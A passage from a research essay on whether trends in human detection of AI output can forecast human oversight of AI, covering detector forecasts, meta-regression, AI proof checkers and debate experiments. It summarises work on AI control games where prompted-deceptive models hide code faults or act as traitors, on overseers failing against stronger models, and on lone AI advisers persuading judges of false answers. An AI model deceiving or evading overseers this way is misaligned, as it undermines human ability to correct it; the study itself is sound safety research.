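Four of the families have at least three successive versions, so the first two can be used to forecast the third. The table shows changes in average AUROC since the first version, in hundredths. The forecast assumes that AUROC changes by the same amount from the second version to the third as it did from the first to the second.

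| Family and detector | Second version | Third version, forecast | Third version, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT | +0.9 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT | −2.6 | −5.1 | −6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet, Fast-DetectGPT | +0.7 | +1.4 | −9.4 |
| Qwen, Fast-DetectGPT | +2.1 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4, RADAR | −5.9 | −11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o, RADAR | +1.1 | +2.2 | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, RADAR | −2.5 | −5.1 | −7.6 |
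| Qwen, RADAR | +1.9 | +3.8 | +2.2 |

The extended line missed the third version's score by 4.0 hundredths on average, slightly worse than the 3.4 hundredths from assuming the third version would score the same as the second. In three of the eight cases, the line also wrongly predicted whether the third version would score higher or lower than the first.

Eight cases from two detectors are too few to conclude that lines never help. The versions were also only months apart, and some were minor updates within one release, so there may have been little trend to find. People and programs also use different cues. Still, each comparison kept the detector and the human texts fixed, which no series of human tests has done, and lines drawn through two points did poorly.

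*EvoBench* could also be useful for a series of human detection tests. Its 21,750 machine texts come with matching human texts, and researchers could show the same people samples from many model versions at one time. That would measure how detectability differed between models up to late 2024 without any change in reviewers. The comparison wouldn't cover newer models, and the texts are public, so they are a poor choice for tests that must stay unseen for years.

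### Pooling separate studies

Few studies compare models directly, so one could instead collect all the studies that tested any model, sort them by year and fit a line to their results. Two large reviews include studies that could be used this way, but neither reports such a trend.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors who judged translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics who judged a poem. The review doesn't calculate a pooled effect because the studies were too different. Its weighted average of 58% covers only a subgroup that includes application statements and academic manuscripts. It groups results by type of content and finds voices easier to recognise than images, and images easier than text. It doesn't test whether accuracy varied with publication year or generator.

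The studies in the review were published over only about 15 months, which is too short a span to support its suggestion that human accuracy "has not meaningfully improved over time". They do show that detection can depend heavily on the generator. In one study, people recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev.

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. They count synthetic text as a deepfake, along with images, audio and video. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 62%. Whether people scored above or below chance depended on the measure. The pooled odds ratio corresponds to 39% accuracy, which is below chance, while the pooled d′ didn't differ significantly from zero. The abstract reports comparisons between types of media and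 between ways of improving detection, such as training with feedback, but no test of whether accuracy varied with publication year or generator.

In a smaller meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments with still images of faces and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. They tested whether accuracy depended on publication year, as well as on study quality, type of deepfake and how participants answered. The abstract reports that these variables made a difference but doesn't give the direction of the effect of publication year.

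Even a clear decline by publication year would be hard to interpret, because papers often appear long after the models they test. Some of the 2026 studies in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed literature only up to December 2023. A regression by year therefore needs to use the date of each model rather than the date of the paper that tested it.

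### What meta-regression can and can't adjust for

The usual tool for finding a trend across studies is meta-regression. It treats each study as one point and fits

d′ᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where xᵢ is the capability or date of the model in study i, and β₁ is the slope. The term eᵢ is the study's sampling error, which is larger in small studies, and uᵢ is whatever else makes the study's result differ from the trend. Studies with less error get more weight, although if the uᵢ are large, all studies count almost equally.

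The slope measures the effect of capability only if the uᵢ are unrelated to capability. Suppose people recognise 62% of audio and 52% of text correctly, the averages reported by Diel and colleagues, and neither figure ever changes. If four fifths of the early studies use audio and one fifth use text, their average is 60%. If later studies reverse the proportions, their average is 54%. A meta-regression would show a six-point decline although nothing had become harder to detect. This is confounding, in which a third factor changes along with the one under study and produces part or all of the apparent effect.

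Adding the medium to the regression would remove the false decline in this example, because both periods include both media. If all the early studies used audio and all the later ones used text, no adjustment could separate the effect of the medium from that of the date. The same applies to every other difference between studies, such as the length of the items, the prompt, the recruitment platform and whether reviewers knew what to look for. In one study in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per factor in a meta-regression, so 30 studies would allow about three factors.

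Quality is especially hard to adjust for. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment where detection ranged from 24% for high-quality deepfakes to 71% for lower-quality ones. *Is this real?* reports a range of 58% to 89% across studies of deepfake videos. If early researchers tested whatever a generator produced and later ones picked only the most convincing outputs, detection would fall even if the generators hadn't improved.

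Researchers can avoid much of the confounding by pooling differences between models instead of scores, because the reviewers, items and rules within one study are at least roughly the same for every model. Detection fell in all four available comparisons for conversation and written text. Converted to one-item d′, the falls are about 0.4 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 0.5 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 0.6 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt, and 0.1 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the revised Dragon prompt. But four differences are too few to fit a slope, especially when the steps between models are of unequal and partly unknown size. The fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also couldn't have been much larger, because detection of GPT-3 was already at chance.

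### A series designed for fitting

To support a fitted curve, a series of studies would first need to test several models per round, not just the newest one. Including small and large models from at least two developers would spread the points along the capability scale. It would also show how much detectability varies among models of similar capability, which is needed to calculate a prediction interval.

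Each round would repeat anchor items from three or four older models, because people who have learned GPT-4's habits may recognise its answers more easily without getting better at recognising a newer model's. If reviewers improve by a similar amount on all the older models, it is more reasonable to assume the same improvement for new outputs. A single correction for the whole round would be wrong if they improve on only one.

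Reviewers and items should also be crossed, meaning that each reviewer judges outputs from many models and many reviewers judge each output. An unusually sharp reviewer then raises the scores of all models about equally. Brown and colleagues gave each model its own group of reviewers, so a difference between groups could be mistaken for a difference between models. Zhao and colleagues collected one verdict per person, which avoids practice and fatigue effects but can't show how much individuals differ. No reviewer should see two models' answers to the same question, because that would allow direct comparison, and the order of models should vary between reviewers.

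A hierarchical model can then estimate all these differences together. For a reviewer r, an item i, a model m and a round t, it could take the form

z[P(flag)] = −cᵣ ± ½(dₘ + aₜ + uᵣ + vᵢ),

with plus for targets and minus for non-targets. Here cᵣ is the reviewer's lean and the sum in brackets is d′. It consists of the average for the model (dₘ), the change in reviewers since the first round (aₜ), the reviewer's skill (uᵣ) and how revealing the item is (vᵢ). The anchor items make it possible to separate aₜ from dₘ.

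The model is hierarchical because it has a second level, where the dₘ values follow a curve:

dₘ = f(capability of m) + wₘ.

Each wₘ is how far model m departs from the curve, and the spread of these values sets the width of the prediction interval. Reviewers or items with few verdicts get estimates closer to the average, so a few lucky guesses by one person have little influence.

### A fixed set of errors

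The same design works for error detection if items with known errors can serve as anchors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of such items. They include long answers in medicine, mathematics and science; short Python programs; and arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. Experts checked the answers and, for most sets, recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. Other experts or held-out annotators also judged many of the items, which gives an idea of how hard those items are.

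| Items | Flawed ones caught | Correct ones accepted | Right error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 98% | 99% | not tested |
| Arguments about those programs | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| Medical answers | 44% | 92% | 34% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 96% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 99% | 87% |

The Python programs would make a poor anchor for expert reviewers, who have almost no room to improve at 98%, but they might still suit less experienced programmers. The medical answers leave plenty of room, with a d′ of about 1.3. The last column matters because a reviewer can reject a flawed answer for a mistaken reason, which would count as a success if the series recorded only "correct" or "flawed".

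The instructions also have to stay the same from round to round. For the last 170 of the 319 medical questions, the clinicians were told that the AI did rather poorly on such questions. One clinician who answered all 319 agreed with the AI on 69% of the earlier questions and 58% of the later ones. The others, as a group, showed no change. If one round included such a warning and the next did not, some reviewers would seem to have become worse at finding errors.

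A fixed set can show whether reviewers have changed, but not whether newer models' errors are harder to find. Many of the flaws came from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers asked models or experts to plant some of them. They chose many of the medical answers because GPT-4 had got them wrong, and the flawed programs because GPT-4 had failed to notice the bugs. Each round would therefore also need errors that the newest models made naturally. The sets are public, so a private set built the same way would be safer for a series that runs for years.

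### How many models and how many judgments

The number of models limits a forecast more than the number of reviewers does. In the GPT-3 series, accuracy scattered around the fitted curves by about four points, or roughly 0.2 in d′. If the underlying trend is a straight line and the models are evenly spaced and scatter around it by about the same amount, the 95% prediction interval for the next model is as follows.

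| Models in the series | Prediction interval for the next one (d′) |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 4.6 |
| 4 | ± 1.4 |
| 6 | ± 0.8 |
| 8 | ± 0.6 |
| 12 | ± 0.5 |

The interval for three models is too wide to be useful, because a line through three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. Even with twelve models, the interval extends about as far on each side as the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was about 0.5 on the one-item scale. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve would widen it further.

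A reasonable target for each model is a standard error of 0.1 in d′. That would take about 320 verdicts on targets and 320 on non-targets if all verdicts were independent, but they aren't when several people judge the same item. In the GPT-5 round by Zhao and colleagues, the published intervals imply 1.7 to 1.9 times the variance of independent verdicts. A crossed design also uses each reviewer repeatedly, so a cautious guess is three times the variance, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 verdicts per model.

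A round with four new models and anchors from two old ones would then need roughly 11,500 verdicts, or about 290 people judging 40 items each. Three rounds would cover twelve new models with about 35,000 verdicts, about nine times as many as Zhao and colleagues collected, but would need fewer than 900 people instead of 3,824.

Collecting four times as many verdicts on the same models would halve the standard error of each d′ but narrow the prediction interval by only about a tenth, because the models would still differ from one another. Going from six models to twelve would narrow it by about a third. Extra verdicts are most useful on the anchors, because any error in the change of reviewers estimated from them affects every new model in the round.

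Measuring error detection takes far more work. If ten people judge each item, 1,900 verdicts require about 95 flawed answers per model, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time has to produce about 1,900 answers to yield that many. At ten minutes per item, the limit Wen and colleagues set for programs, one round would take about 1,900 hours of reviewing. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and at that pace the round would take about 5,600 hours.

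### Forecasts published in advance

Before each round, the researchers should publish a forecast for every new model, together with the capability scale, the curve and the width of the interval. Otherwise they could choose whichever scale and curve turned out to fit. They can compare several curves, including a forecast of no change, which did slightly better than the straight line on the machine detectors.

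A fair score has to reward accuracy without rewarding false precision. One standard choice, for a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ and a result y, is

penalty = ((y − μ) / σ)² + 2 ln σ.

Suppose one curve predicts a d′ of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the result is 0.45, the first has the lower penalty (−4.4 against −2.4) because its prediction was both close and precise. If the result is 0.7, the second has a much lower penalty (−2.0 against 4.4) because the first curve's standard deviation was far too small for an error of 0.3.

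One round with four new models gives each curve four scores, but they aren't independent. The models share the same reviewers and the same correction for how those reviewers have changed, so an error in that correction would affect every forecast's score in the round. A curve could beat the no-change forecast once by luck, so it would have to do so over several rounds before there was much reason to extend it to untested models.

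## From a detection trend to a forecast of oversight

If a curve has beaten the no-change forecast over several rounds, it can predict how similar reviewers will score on the same test with the next model. A forecast of oversight has to cover people who look for mistakes, sometimes in work they couldn't do themselves, and usually with help from other AI systems, so the curve could predict the test scores correctly and still be wrong about oversight.

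### Recognising the author and finding the mistake

A forecast of oversight based on authorship scores assumes that error detection falls along with them. One way to check this is to have the same people judge both who wrote a text and whether it is true. Spitale and colleagues did this with 697 people in five countries, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, using true and false tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. Participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from people's, but they recognised most of the false ones, scoring 0.92 on those by people and 0.89 on those by GPT-3.

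People can therefore find falsehoods in AI text even when they cannot tell that an AI wrote it. The two scores cover only false tweets, so general suspicion may have raised both. Still, the gap between them is small, and one would have expected a much worse result from an authorship score at chance.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid as the doctors'. The results probably differ from those for the tweets because a false tweet may contradict something readers already know, while judging medical advice takes medical knowledge.

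Oversight can also get worse without any decline in detection. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers knew that a model had written everything they checked, but they approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained on human feedback.

The two abilities may be related within a person. Loth and colleagues asked for separate ratings of source and authenticity, and participants who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better on both (correlations of 0.35 and 0.29). But *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that identifying the source and evaluating the content are functionally independent processes. Neither result shows whether the two scores fall together from one model generation to the next, because the relationship between two abilities across people doesn't determine whether their averages change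 together over time.

### Answers that nobody can check

Researchers can extend a series on authorship detection indefinitely, however capable models become, because they know which texts they generated with a model. They can extend a series on error detection only as long as someone can establish which outputs are wrong, and the forecast is mostly about systems for which nobody can. Khan, Hughes and colleagues write in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that once models surpass expert knowledge, there will be "no ground truth to rely on".

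The data become misleading before that limit, because the experts who write the answer key start to miss errors too. Here is an invented example in which reviewers always catch 60% of the errors that the experts can recognise and 5% of the others.

| Per 100 wrong answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the experts recognise | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, caught by reviewers | 36 | 12 |
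| Other errors caught by reviewers | 2 | 4 |
| Published hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| True hit rate | 38% | 16% |

The published trend is flat even though the true hit rate falls by more than half. When reviewers catch an error that the answer key missed, the catch counts against them as a false alarm, because the key lists that answer as correct.

Researchers can avoid this by making the reviewer weaker instead of the model stronger. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The reviewers could not read the story and depended on AI advisers that could. Other people who had read the story supplied the correct answers, so researchers could score the reviewers' judgments. But these reviewers lacked information, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may differ from their overseers in reasoning ability instead. This matters because a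 reviewer can follow a quotation from a story they haven't read, but gains little from seeing every line of a proof they can't follow.

Some answers can eventually be checked by other means. A prediction comes true or doesn't, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. But most proofs are written in ordinary language, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that automatic translation into formal language still has trouble with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary language. Researchers can also plant errors, but only ones that they can think of or their tools can generate, and those may be easier to find than the errors a stronger model makes by itself.

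### Portraits and proofs checked by AI

A trend in unaided human detection also leaves out the help people could get from AI models. GPT-5 was better than people at picking out its own short answers. Kim and colleagues made a second comparison, using portraits, by giving 19 vision models 198 of the portraits that 1,667 adults had judged. The models saw the same four labelled practice images and then judged one portrait at a time. Real and AI portraits counted equally in the score, as in the human test.

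In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 88.5% scored by adults in their twenties. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five new releases, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. A June forecast of assisted review would have been out of date in July, whether it relied on people's scores or models' scores.

| Judge | Correct | AI portraits missed | Real photographs called AI |
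|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 85% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 87% | 21% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (June) | 58% | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 93% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 89% | 0% | 23% |

The models are much more biased towards one answer than people are. The criterion (c), which measures this bias, was close to 0 in every human age group but ranged from −1.10 to +1.45 among the models. Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity of all, with a d′ of 3.41 against about 2.4 for adults in their twenties, but it labelled so many real photographs as AI-generated that its score was no better than theirs. If one portrait in 100 were AI-generated, it would find that one and wrongly flag about 22 real ones.

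Someone could correct such a lean by adjusting the threshold on labelled examples, though this is much harder for work that nobody can check than for portraits. The models' verdicts were also unstable. About a quarter changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different practice images, partly because some models answered identical prompts differently. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over five repeats but scored only 84.5% in one of them.

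A model's general capability was a poor guide to its score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost 23 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company. The top new models' scores may be too high, because the photographs come from a public collection and the test images had been online since August 2025, so the models could have seen them in training. Kim and colleagues didn't test people working with a model, and earlier studies found that such teams often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better judge.

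Checking proofs is closer to what oversight requires, because the task is to find errors. Naik and colleagues had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already marked. With correct and flawed proofs weighted equally, the models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). If a small model can check proofs nearly as well as a frontier model, an overseer may not need to be as capable as the system it oversees, which would favor schemes that use trusted weaker models to check stronger ones.

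The gap was larger for the error that matters most, accepting a flawed proof. On average, the smaller models did this 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled in a missing step itself without reporting that it was missing. The smaller models were also up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

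To fix this, the researchers searched for prompts that made the models check proofs in different ways. One prompt used the models' habit of filling gaps by telling them to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With 12 verdicts per proof and at least 8 favourable ones needed for acceptance, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three sets of proofs, about level with the frontier models. But the search relied on hundreds of proofs with known marks. The study also varied the checker and kept the proofs the same, so it doesn't show what happens to a fixed checker as the models writing the proofs get stronger.

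### Checkers with the same blind spots

An AI checker helps most if it notices errors that the author of the work would miss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this becomes less likely as models improve. Comparing how often two models agree isn't enough to show it, since accurate models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The researchers therefore started from

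similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked its 7-billion-parameter relative as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was about ten points more accurate.

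*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier models judging pairs of answers were more accurate than open models on one benchmark but shared more of their errors. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40), so buying a checker from another company may not help much. The pattern isn't universal, since on a second benchmark the frontier models lost most of their accuracy advantage and the Gemini models' errors were barely more correlated than the open models'.

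Shared errors can reduce detection even while both models improve. Suppose an author and a checker each answer two-choice questions, with the same error rate p and an error correlation r. They are both wrong on

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

of the questions, and the checker then approves the author's mistake. The newer pair below uses the correlation of 0.42, and the other inputs are invented.

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
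|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 5% |
| Error correlation | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Both wrong | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Share of the author's errors that the checker misses | 28% | 45% |

Halving the error rate removes only about a fifth of the undetected errors. If their errors were unrelated, the newer pair would both be wrong on just 0.25% of questions.

The same problem affects a person who works with a model. An adult in their twenties with a d′ of 2.4 could work with GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a d′ of 3.1. If their impressions were uncorrelated among AI portraits and among non-AI portraits, and were combined perfectly, the pair would have a d′ of √(2.4² + 3.1²), or about 3.9, and would be right about 97% of the time. Sol alone would be right 94% of the time with a neutral criterion. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would be right only about 95% of the time. Some correlation is likely,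 since most of the models, like people, had more trouble with ChatGPT-4o's portraits than with Imagen 3's.

### Oversight as a game between models

Engels and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to turn such relationships into a forecast. In their framework, an overseer with a game rating of G beats an opponent with a rating of H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in 11. The researchers measured general capability with Chatbot Arena ratings. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the models' results followed the predicted curve, which levelled off once the models had discovered the strategy.

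The researchers then had language models play four games that resemble oversight: finding a hidden traitor in a group discussion, judging a debate, finding hidden faults in code, and keeping a simulated AI under control. In debate, more capable judges did better, but on the main set of questions more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, greater capability helped opponents a lot and overseers only a little. The opponents improved mainly because more of their faults worked as intended. Working faults from more capable models were no more likely to escape detection. Overseers' win rate can therefore fall even if they haven't become worse at detection.

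The published forecasts concern nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal capability, ratings rise point for point with capability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points each give 76% × 76%, or about 58%. Three steps give 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If overseers have no advantage at equal capability, a single step is best.

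For a 400-point gap in general capability, and with the best number of steps, the fitted lines imply these success rates:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated control | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the rates for the other games, but it is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The calculation also assumes that none of the lines levels off at high capability, although the framework includes levelling off.

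All the players were language models, so the results show how oversight depends on the abilities of both sides and bear directly on plans to have one AI check another, but they don't show where people fall on these curves. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, and they learn or tire in ways that models don't. The opponents were also deceptive only because they were prompted to be. Researchers could fill the largest gap by having people play the overseer against the same series of models. If people performed like an overseer with a fixed rating, their results would get worse with each model generation in the code game and stay level in debate.

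Forecasting risk from a success rate per game also requires the number of occasions on which oversight must succeed and some idea of whether people could recover from a failure. Engels and colleagues point out that if oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks each time. At 90% success per occasion, that chance falls below one half after seven occasions.

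### Human judges of AI debates

Of the four games, only debate has substantial evidence from people. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Studies usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. If Engels and colleagues' pattern holds for people, stronger debaters should not change the judge's accuracy.

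Khan and colleagues got a more favourable result with language models as judges. They built 20 debaters of different strengths from four models and measured how often each persuaded the judge. More persuasive models made judges more accurate when two copies of the same debater argued against each other, but less accurate when a single model advised the judge. A likely reason is that a more persuasive debater is better at exposing the other side's false claims, while a more persuasive lone adviser is better at defending a false claim and has no opponent. Other experiments with model judges found smaller gains. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win raised accuracy by 4 points, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters helped only marginally.

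Khan and colleagues' main experiment with human judges used one strong debater model, GPT-4-Turbo, so it can't show a trend across models. The closest thing to a comparison of debater skill is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which people judged both human and AI debaters.

| Who argued | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | 74% | 84% |
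| AI (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

The AI systems in the 2023 experiment were much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer. Replacing them with people raised judges' accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 points with one adviser. This is what we would expect if skilled arguers help judges in debate and mislead them when there is no opponent, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment in the last row used the same source of questions but different judges and rules, so the 10-point rise from 78% to 88% can't be attributed to better models alone. Unaided judges in that experiment were right 60% of the time. When judges were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, which suggests that a stronger debater would have helped.

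Those judges also had software that they might not have elsewhere. It marked quotations that really appeared in the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that fits it. Debate did help people judge claims closer to everyday life in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

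In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can sway human judges regardless of the truth. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, sometimes for the true culprit and sometimes for an innocent suspect. On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's share of verdicts was therefore about 17 points higher when it used a device than when its opponent did.

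The researchers kept only debates in which the device changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate. None of the four types of device had a significant effect by itself. In a real contest, both debaters could use the same devices, and the effects might cancel out. The devices would lower accuracy if the debater with the wrong answer relied on them more, which seems plausible because that side has less evidence.

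Win rates can be counted without knowing the right answers, so they can be collected even for oversight beyond human ability. On their own, though, they can't show whether the judge is becoming more or less accurate. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judge accuracy rose with the win rate in debate but fell as the win rate rose when the judge had a single adviser.

### The trend as an early warning

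The best case for extrapolating anyway is that a warning doesn't have to be precise to be useful. Training reviewers, building better tools and arranging independent checks take time, and an organisation that waits for proof that its reviewers can't cope will start too late. If preparing costs $1 million and being unprepared would cost $20 million, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 5%. A forecast with a very wide interval can still show that the chance is above 5%. Engels and colleagues add that aviation and nuclear power have numerical safety standards, so even a rough estimate of how often oversight fails would be a step towards similar rules for AI.

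The best argument against using authorship detection as a warning is that a warning is useful only if it appears more often when oversight is failing than when it isn't. Authorship detection has a poor record on this. In 2021, people did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3's writing, although Spitale's participants could still recognise most of its false tweets as false. A warning triggered by chance-level detection would have gone off for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, whose answers people identified fairly well.

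An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that reviewers will fail with the next generation. If authorship scores fall in 80% of the cases where oversight fails and in 60% of the cases where it doesn't, seeing them fall raises the 20% to only

(20% × 80%) / (20% × 80% + 80% × 60%) = 25%.

If an error-detection score falls just as often before a failure but in only 20% of cases where no failure follows, seeing it fall raises the chance of failure to 50%. That would justify a good deal of spending on preparation, whereas the first result is hardly worth acting on unless preparation is cheap. Neither score shows when a failure would happen or exactly how likely it is.

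A fall in error detection is a good reason to test reviewers on the actual work they oversee, with the tools they actually use. A steady trend is harder to interpret. Detection can look steady because the experts who write the answer key are missing the same errors as the reviewers, and a human-AI team's accuracy can rise while the person in it catches less. Reviewers may therefore need testing even when measured detection hasn't fallen.
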